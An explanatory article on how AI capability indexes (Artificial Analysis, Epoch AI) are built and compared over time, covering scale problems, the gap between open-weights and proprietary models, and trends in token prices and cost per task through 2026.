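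The trends page uses the Progress Index to chart the leading labs, countries and open-weights models over time, and to set the thresholds for its charts of falling prices. Artificial Analysis still uses the Intelligence Index as the headline number for new models. In November, for example, it announced Meta's Muse Ember with an Intelligence Index score of 36. The two scales are separate, so a Progress Index value can't fill a gap in a series of Intelligence Index scores. The Progress Index has its own version number, currently v1, which belongs beside any figure taken from it.

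### A reconstruction from archived leaderboards

Before the Progress Index existed, a Substack author who writes as datamager built something similar. The August 2026 post starts from the same puzzle, but the top score was then 61 because version 4.1.1 was not yet out. The author used the Internet Archive to recover Artificial Analysis leaderboards from four periods of the index since 2025, then fitted the results for individual tests with item response theory.

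School exams stay comparable by repeating a few questions of known difficulty. Datamager instead used models as the fixed points, because test questions leak into training data while a released model stays the same. A model's score never changes once it is set. OpenAI's o1, as launched in December 2024, scores 1200. GPT-4 Turbo scores 530, GPT-5 scores 1571, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model in the reconstruction, scores 1900.

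The post projects the frontier at two rates, 302 and 519 points a year, which would take it to about 2,346 or 2,667 by the end of 2027. It doesn't explain which period each rate comes from. A rough calculation from the published scores shows that progress on this scale slowed, from about 560 points a year between o1 and GPT-5 (371 points in eight months) to about 360 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (329 points in about eleven months).

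That finding would be important if the scale were reliable, but the scale is one person's unreviewed work, and the code had been promised but not released when the post appeared. Freezing the scores keeps past results from changing, but it also preserves any mistake in an early estimate. The reconstruction also ranks GPT-5.6 Sol first, while Artificial Analysis at the time ranked both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 above it.

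The post makes testable predictions. It said GPQA Diamond was already useless for separating top models and predicted that Terminal-Bench 2.1 would stay useful until about October. Artificial Analysis dropped both in September. The post also predicted that SciCode and τ³-Banking would stay useful past 2028. Artificial Analysis dropped those too by the end of October, though a test can be dropped for reasons other than being too easy.

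### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a check on pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better check, because it combines results on more than 50 benchmarks and does not depend on Artificial Analysis's choice of tests. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and reports the uncertainty in both. The scale has no maximum. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

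Unlike datamager, Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as new results arrive. Old scores can move by a few points, so a quoted score also needs a date here. Most scores have an error range as well. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, stood at 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Artificial Analysis put the same model five points above GPT-5 on version 3.0 of its index. The model was therefore an advance on both indexes, but a five-point gain on one is not the same size as on the other.

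Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the most recent two years as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and labs turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The evaluation group METR tracks a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which supports Epoch AI's finding.

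Intelligence Index scores are not enough to confirm or refute this. The suspected change falls within version 1, and no later version was in use long enough to establish a trend. Datamager's numbers don't show a similar speed-up, but the early ones are the least reliable because the archived leaderboards start only in 2025.

### Can progress accelerate on a scale without units?

A deeper objection to all of these scales, including Epoch AI's, is that no theory of intelligence gives a reason to treat equal differences in score as equal differences in intelligence, as the theory of heat does for degrees on a thermometer. The essay *General capability* argues that measures of AI are "numerical gestures toward, not readings of" whatever is really changing, and that every curve of progress gets its shape from the scale someone chose.

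The same progress can look steady on one measure and explosive on another. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, if the best score rose by ten points every year, Epoch AI's chart would show a straight line, while a time horizon of one hour would quadruple each year to 4, 16 and then 64 hours. According to the essay, treating capability as proportional to the time horizon leads to the absurd conclusion that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was bigger than all the progress before it.

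In item response theory, an analyst can stretch the top of the capability scale, replace σ with a curve that undoes the stretching, and get exactly the same predictions, so no set of test results could show which version of the scale is right.

Even with a single agreed formula, the distances between models are much less reliable than their order, so a rate calculated from those distances can be unstable even when the ranking is stable. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale to measure AI prices at constant quality. Leaving out benchmarks that may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, which had a correlation of 0.998 with the original. But the distances changed enough to shift the estimated rate of price change by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a main estimate of a 0.73 fall.

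Epoch AI concedes part of the objection, saying that the slope of its trend has no meaning as a number and that only a change in slope does. This is a good answer to the complaint that 130 and 150 are arbitrary, because a line that becomes 90% steeper still does so after any linear rescaling of the axis. The objection still holds if the axis can be rescaled nonlinearly, which can add or remove an acceleration.

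A stronger reply comes from measurement theory. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* covers additive conjoint measurement, which sets conditions under which a scale of differences is more than a convention. In its simplest model, the Rasch model, every test has the same slope, so an AI model that beats another on one test should beat it on all of them, apart from chance. The version 5.0 results break this rule badly. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, but scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A single scale may still be a useful summary of such results, but it doesn't have the status of a physical measurement.

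Another option is to define score levels by what a question demands, so that a model's score doesn't shift when newer models arrive. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* does this. One dimension follows the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer. The study found almost entirely linear trends and no sign of a change of pace, which seems to contradict Epoch AI. But it covers only text questions, none above level 5, and includes no agentic tasks, so it could easily miss the gains from reasoning models.

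Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for a speed-up on several measures, including the time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. Agreement between them would be some evidence of a speed-up, but weaker than it might appear, because the analysis takes logarithms of the time horizon and uses the logistic formula for mathematics, and both choices turn repeated multiplication into equal steps. Claims about acceleration are safest when they name the quantity that accelerated. "The length of task that models can complete began doubling faster in late 2024" can be true or false without any theory of intelligence, but whether "AI progress accelerated by 40%" is true depends on the scale.

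## Comparing open and closed models, and the price of a given score

People often cite the Intelligence Index to show that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones, or that AI of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. The first claim depends on the difference between two index scores, and the second on the price of models above a given score. A new version of the index can change either result even if no lab has released a model or cut a price.

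### The gap in points

Anyone can download and host an open-weights model, so several companies may compete to sell access to the same one. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* avoids the term "open source" because many of these models have licenses too restrictive to qualify.

| Date | Version | Best open-weights model | Best proprietary model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.0 | DeepSeek R1 0528, 68 | Grok 4, 73 | 5 |
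| January 2026 | 4.0 | GLM-4.7, 42 | GPT-5.2, 51 | 9 |
| February 2026 | 4.0 | GLM-5, 50 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | 7 |
| April 20, 2026 | 4.0 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | Three models at 57 | 3 |
| April 23, 2026 | 4.0 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 | 6 |
| June 16, 2026 | 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | Claude Opus 4.8, 56 | 12 |
| July 17, 2026 | 4.1 | Kimi K3, 57 (weights promised) | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 3 |

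The June row leaves out Fable 5, which was unavailable at the time. Including it would make the gap 16.

The gap between the best open and closed models depends heavily on the day it is measured. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) put Moonshot AI's model three points behind the leaders, and three days later GPT-5.5 doubled the gap. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 closed most of the gap that OpenAI's o1 had opened, new proprietary models widened it, R1's May update narrowed it, and Grok 4 widened it again. Artificial Analysis called the gap "steady" over the year as a whole. For a time in early 2025, the open model DeepSeek V3 0324 led all models that answer without reasoning first.

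The three-point gap in July counts Kimi K3 as an open model, but when Artificial Analysis (2026) reported its score, Moonshot AI had only said that it planned to release the weights. The best model people could download at the time was Z AI's GLM-5.2, which scored 51, nine points behind Fable 5. By August 21, the research firm SemiAnalysis was counting Kimi K3 as an open model.

The gap between open and closed models widened to 12 points in June because the index moved from version 4.0 to version 4.1. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 61.4 to 56, while Kimi K2.6, an open model, fell from 54 to 43. Kimi K2.6 had been about seven points behind Opus 4.8 on the old tests, but even the best open models were 12 behind on the new ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the two leading open models on version 4.1, had been out since April.

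The new version lowered the scores of certain models, including the best open ones. Google's proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro also lost 11 points, so the drops do not show that the new tests' focus on agents exposed a weakness specific to open models. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the same tests a month later.

### How many months behind

The lag in months is the time since a proprietary model first matched the score of today's best open model. It depends only on the order in which models pass a score, so stretching the scale doesn't change it. A new set of tests can change it if the models rank differently on those tests.

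Epoch AI found on its own capabilities index that the best open models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so a gap in points does not convert into months at a fixed rate.

How far open models trail closed ones depends heavily on the index, as Kimi K2.6 shows. On the Intelligence Index, the top score first passed 54 when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19, so Kimi K2.6 was two months behind at its release on April 20. On Epoch AI's index it scored 151.6, which Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier, in November 2025. The five-month lag is itself uncertain because Kimi K2.6's error range runs from 148.4 to 159.3. Taken at face value, the low end would put it eight months behind and the high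 end level with the best models available.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole period. They divide it into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. For reasoning models, catching up took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to DeepSeek's updated R1. For agents, it took 4.8 months from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6, or six months from GPT-5.2 to GLM-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

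The direction seems right, but three eras are too few to support a claim as precise as "halves", especially when the last one has two possible values. The figures also describe how fast a capability spreads, not how far behind the open models are. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests.

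In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, offers an explanation for such mismatches. Lambert expects open models to always be catching up with closed ones, but thinks a single number doesn't show which abilities they have caught up on. The industry's focus shifts every 12 to 18 months. The richest US labs pay enormous sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks for models to practice on, and other labs, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. On this account, Chinese labs can keep up on any skill that an environment can imitate, including the tests in the index, but will struggle more in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the training data is private.

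Kimi K3's quick recovery on version 4.1 fits this account. So do the results on Terminal-Bench-Science in version 5.0, where low scores on that test alone put most open models more than seven index points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis keeps a live chart showing the current overall gap between open and proprietary models on version 5.0.1.

Most of the top-scoring open models are now Chinese. In mid-October 2026, the leading American open model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, scored 26 on version 4.3.2 of the index, about half of GPT-6 Astra's score. In a podcast, apparently from early December, Brand and Lambert discussed a new American model that was about six months behind the closed leaders. Lambert said US open models had usually been eight to nine months behind, and Chinese ones four to six months.

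### What a million tokens costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word, and charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. In its 2025 reports, Artificial Analysis combined the two prices on the assumption that a user sends three tokens for each one received:

(3 × input price + output price) / 4

It then tracked how this blended price fell for models above a given score.

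| Fall in price | Period | Score level | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 times | March 2023 to early 2025 | GPT-4's level | 2.0 |
| About 32 times | September 2024 to early 2025 | Above 50 | 2.0 |
| About 4 times, from $0.26 to $0.063 | April to June 2025 | 50 or more | 2.0 |
| About 2 times or more | July to September 2025 | 40 or more | 3.0 |
| 128 times | During 2025 | o1's level | 4.0 |

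These claims have different starting points and score levels, so multiplying them together would be meaningless. They broadly agree with outside evidence. The first row implies a price fall of roughly 30-fold a year, and Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance chosen, so a claim about falling prices means little unless it specifies that level.

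A buyer who always chooses the newest top model has seen little of the 128-fold fall in price. Artificial Analysis describes the declines in the top model's price, from GPT-4 to o1 to GPT-5.2, as gradual and stepwise.

In the same report, Artificial Analysis said on one slide that GPT-4-level models had become more than 1,000 times cheaper, and on another that they had become 100 times cheaper. The 1,000 comes from prices per token. The 100 seems to come from multiplying three rough efficiency gains. Smaller models need a tenth of the computing, and better software and better chips each cut the cost to a third, which brings it to 1/90 of the original. Artificial Analysis calls these factors "highly indicative", and it repeated the figure of 100 in all four of its 2025 reports while prices kept falling. The 1,000 is therefore best read as the claim about prices, with the 100 illustrating why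 costs fell.

The same slide shows why bills can still rise. Larger models need about 5 times the computing per query, reasoning uses 10 times as many tokens, and agents make 20 times as many requests as a chatbot. Together these multiply the computing by 1,000, so even after the 90-fold saving, a job costs about 11 times as much as one query to the original GPT-4. Artificial Analysis found that a single complex query to a deep research service in mid-2025 could cost up to $28.

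A fixed cutoff also changes meaning when the tests change. In mid-2025, Artificial Analysis described a score of 50 or more as "frontier-level", although the best models then scored above 70. In January 2026, under version 4.0, GPT-5.2 was the only model to reach 50, so the cheapest model at that cutoff was also the highest-scoring one. At low cutoffs, differences far too small for the index to measure reliably can decide which models qualify. In a copy of the version 4.0 scores, MEO Advisors lists GPT-4 at 12.8, GPT-4o mini at 12.6 and IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B at 12.4, so whether the last two count as GPT-4-level depends on a few tenths of a point.

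### Why token prices stopped being enough

Price per token is a fair guide to cost only if models use similar numbers of tokens, and reasoning models use many more than others. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro an altered version of the Monty Hall probability puzzle. GPT-4o wrote about 185 tokens and wrongly gave the answer to the standard puzzle. Gemini wrote 1,967 and got it right. Across all of version 2 of the index, reasoning models averaged about 78 million output tokens and other models 10 million. At that ratio, a reasoning model with half the token price would still cost almost four times as much for its output.

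Artificial Analysis therefore began to report the cost of running each model through the whole index, calculated from the model's token prices and the number of tokens it used. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) spent $371 on Kimi K2.5, more than on other open models but much less than on the leading proprietary ones. Google said Gemini 3.5 Flash often ran at less than half the cost of competing models, but *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that it cost more to run through the index than Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the total rises whenever Artificial Analysis adds questions, and it is a poor guide to the price of one job.

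Cost per task, which Artificial Analysis introduced with version 4.1 in June 2026, deals with the second problem. The launch announcement described it as the total cost divided by the number of tasks. The current method also weights each evaluation as the index does, which can change the result a lot. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 short questions and AA-Briefcase has 91 long projects, but each counts for 15% of the index. If a question costs 1 cent and a project costs $5, dividing the total by 3,091 tasks gives 16 cents, while weighting the two evaluations equally gives about $2.50, and neither figure is close to what a buyer would pay for a question or a project.

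Version 4.1 also took account of cached tokens. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for the part they have already processed. The blended price now assumes seven cached tokens and two new input tokens for each output token:

(7 × cached price + 2 × input price + output price) / 10

OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* lists that model's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on cached input tokens. The new formula gives (7 + 20 + 50) / 10 = $7.70, which matches the figure Artificial Analysis lists. The old formula gives $20. Joining the 2025 price charts to current figures would therefore show a fall of more than 60% that comes only from the change in formula, not from lower prices for customers.

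### Score against cost

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5 at 60 points and $2.75 per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 points and $1.04 per task. Fable 5 cost 2.6 times as much, and its one-point lead may not be real because it is within the index's margin of error. If one point meant one more task completed out of every 100, using Fable 5 instead of Sol would have cost an extra $171 for each additional task completed.

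Fable 5 may still have been worth the money for buyers who needed long business reports. It led GPT-5.6 Sol by 88 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 62% of comparisons. Its lead on GDPval-AA was only 12 points.

Score divided by cost is a poor measure of value because it can rank a very weak model first if the model is cheap enough. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78. That is 1,100 points per dollar against 31, a 35-fold advantage for DeepSeek's model. A model that scored 5 at a tenth of a cent per task would beat both, at 5,000 points per dollar. But nobody can combine two models that score 44 into one that scores 88, and a task too hard for the cheaper model may stay too hard however many times it tries.

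Under the same rough assumption about what a point means, choosing Opus 4.8 for 100 tasks costs $174 more and completes 12 more of them, or $14.50 per additional task completed. That is well worth paying if a failure takes up an hour of a lawyer's time, but not if the task is sorting emails.

Buyers can make that judgment themselves from a chart of the best score available at each cost. Artificial Analysis draws a line, called the Pareto frontier, through the models that no other model beats on both score and cost. The table applies the same comparison to a selection of models on version 4.1. Its figures are from mid-July, except for DeepSeek's, which is from June.

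| Model | Score | Cost per task | Better choice in this list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 44 | $0.04 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | $0.21 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | 51 | $0.26 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | 54 | $0.31 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 51 | $0.32 | Grok 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 | – |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 55 | $0.99 | Kimi K3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | $1.04 | – |
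| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 56 | $1.80 | Kimi K3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 60 | $2.75 | – |

Moving from DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5.6 Luna costs about 2 cents per extra point. The last point, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Fable 5, costs $1.71. A week earlier, GLM-5.2 was still the cheapest model at its level. Fable 5 soon lost its place too, when Claude Opus 5 arrived on July 24 with 61 points at $2.03, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*.

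The line is inexact, because a one-point difference in score can put a model on it or take it off. It also covers only what providers charge. The programmer Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model small enough to run on some laptops, scored 52 on the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna (max). For someone running it at home, the price per token matters less than the computer they need and how long they wait for a response.

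### Costs in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reported on September 2 that the model scored 59 at $0.58 per task. That is 44% less than the $1.04 per task at which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 59 seven weeks earlier, in July. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the index moved to version 4.1.1 in between, and GPT-5.6 Sol (max) scored 61 on the new version.

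A week later, GPT-6 Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 for the top score on version 4.3 of the index, at about 40% of Fable's cost per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI had still raised its token prices, setting Astra's at 2.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The same models cost more per task on version 5 of the index. Artificial Analysis listed low-effort GPT-6 Astra at $0.82 per task on version 4.3.2 and $1.42 on version 5.0.1, probably because the new tasks are longer. GPT-6 Astra's most expensive effort setting costs 4.4 times as much as its cheapest, or about $6 per task on version 5.0.1.

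Comparisons within version 5 are safer. In November, Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) at 36 points for a third of the cost per task. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol took over most of the cost frontier. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol equaled GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra tied for first place.

Even these figures can become outdated without a new model or a new version. Fable 5's cost per task fell from $3.25 in June to $2.75 in July, both on version 4.1. Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at temporary prices, all of which Willison reported were scheduled to double on December 1. A cost per task from October would then be half of what a customer pays now for the same work.
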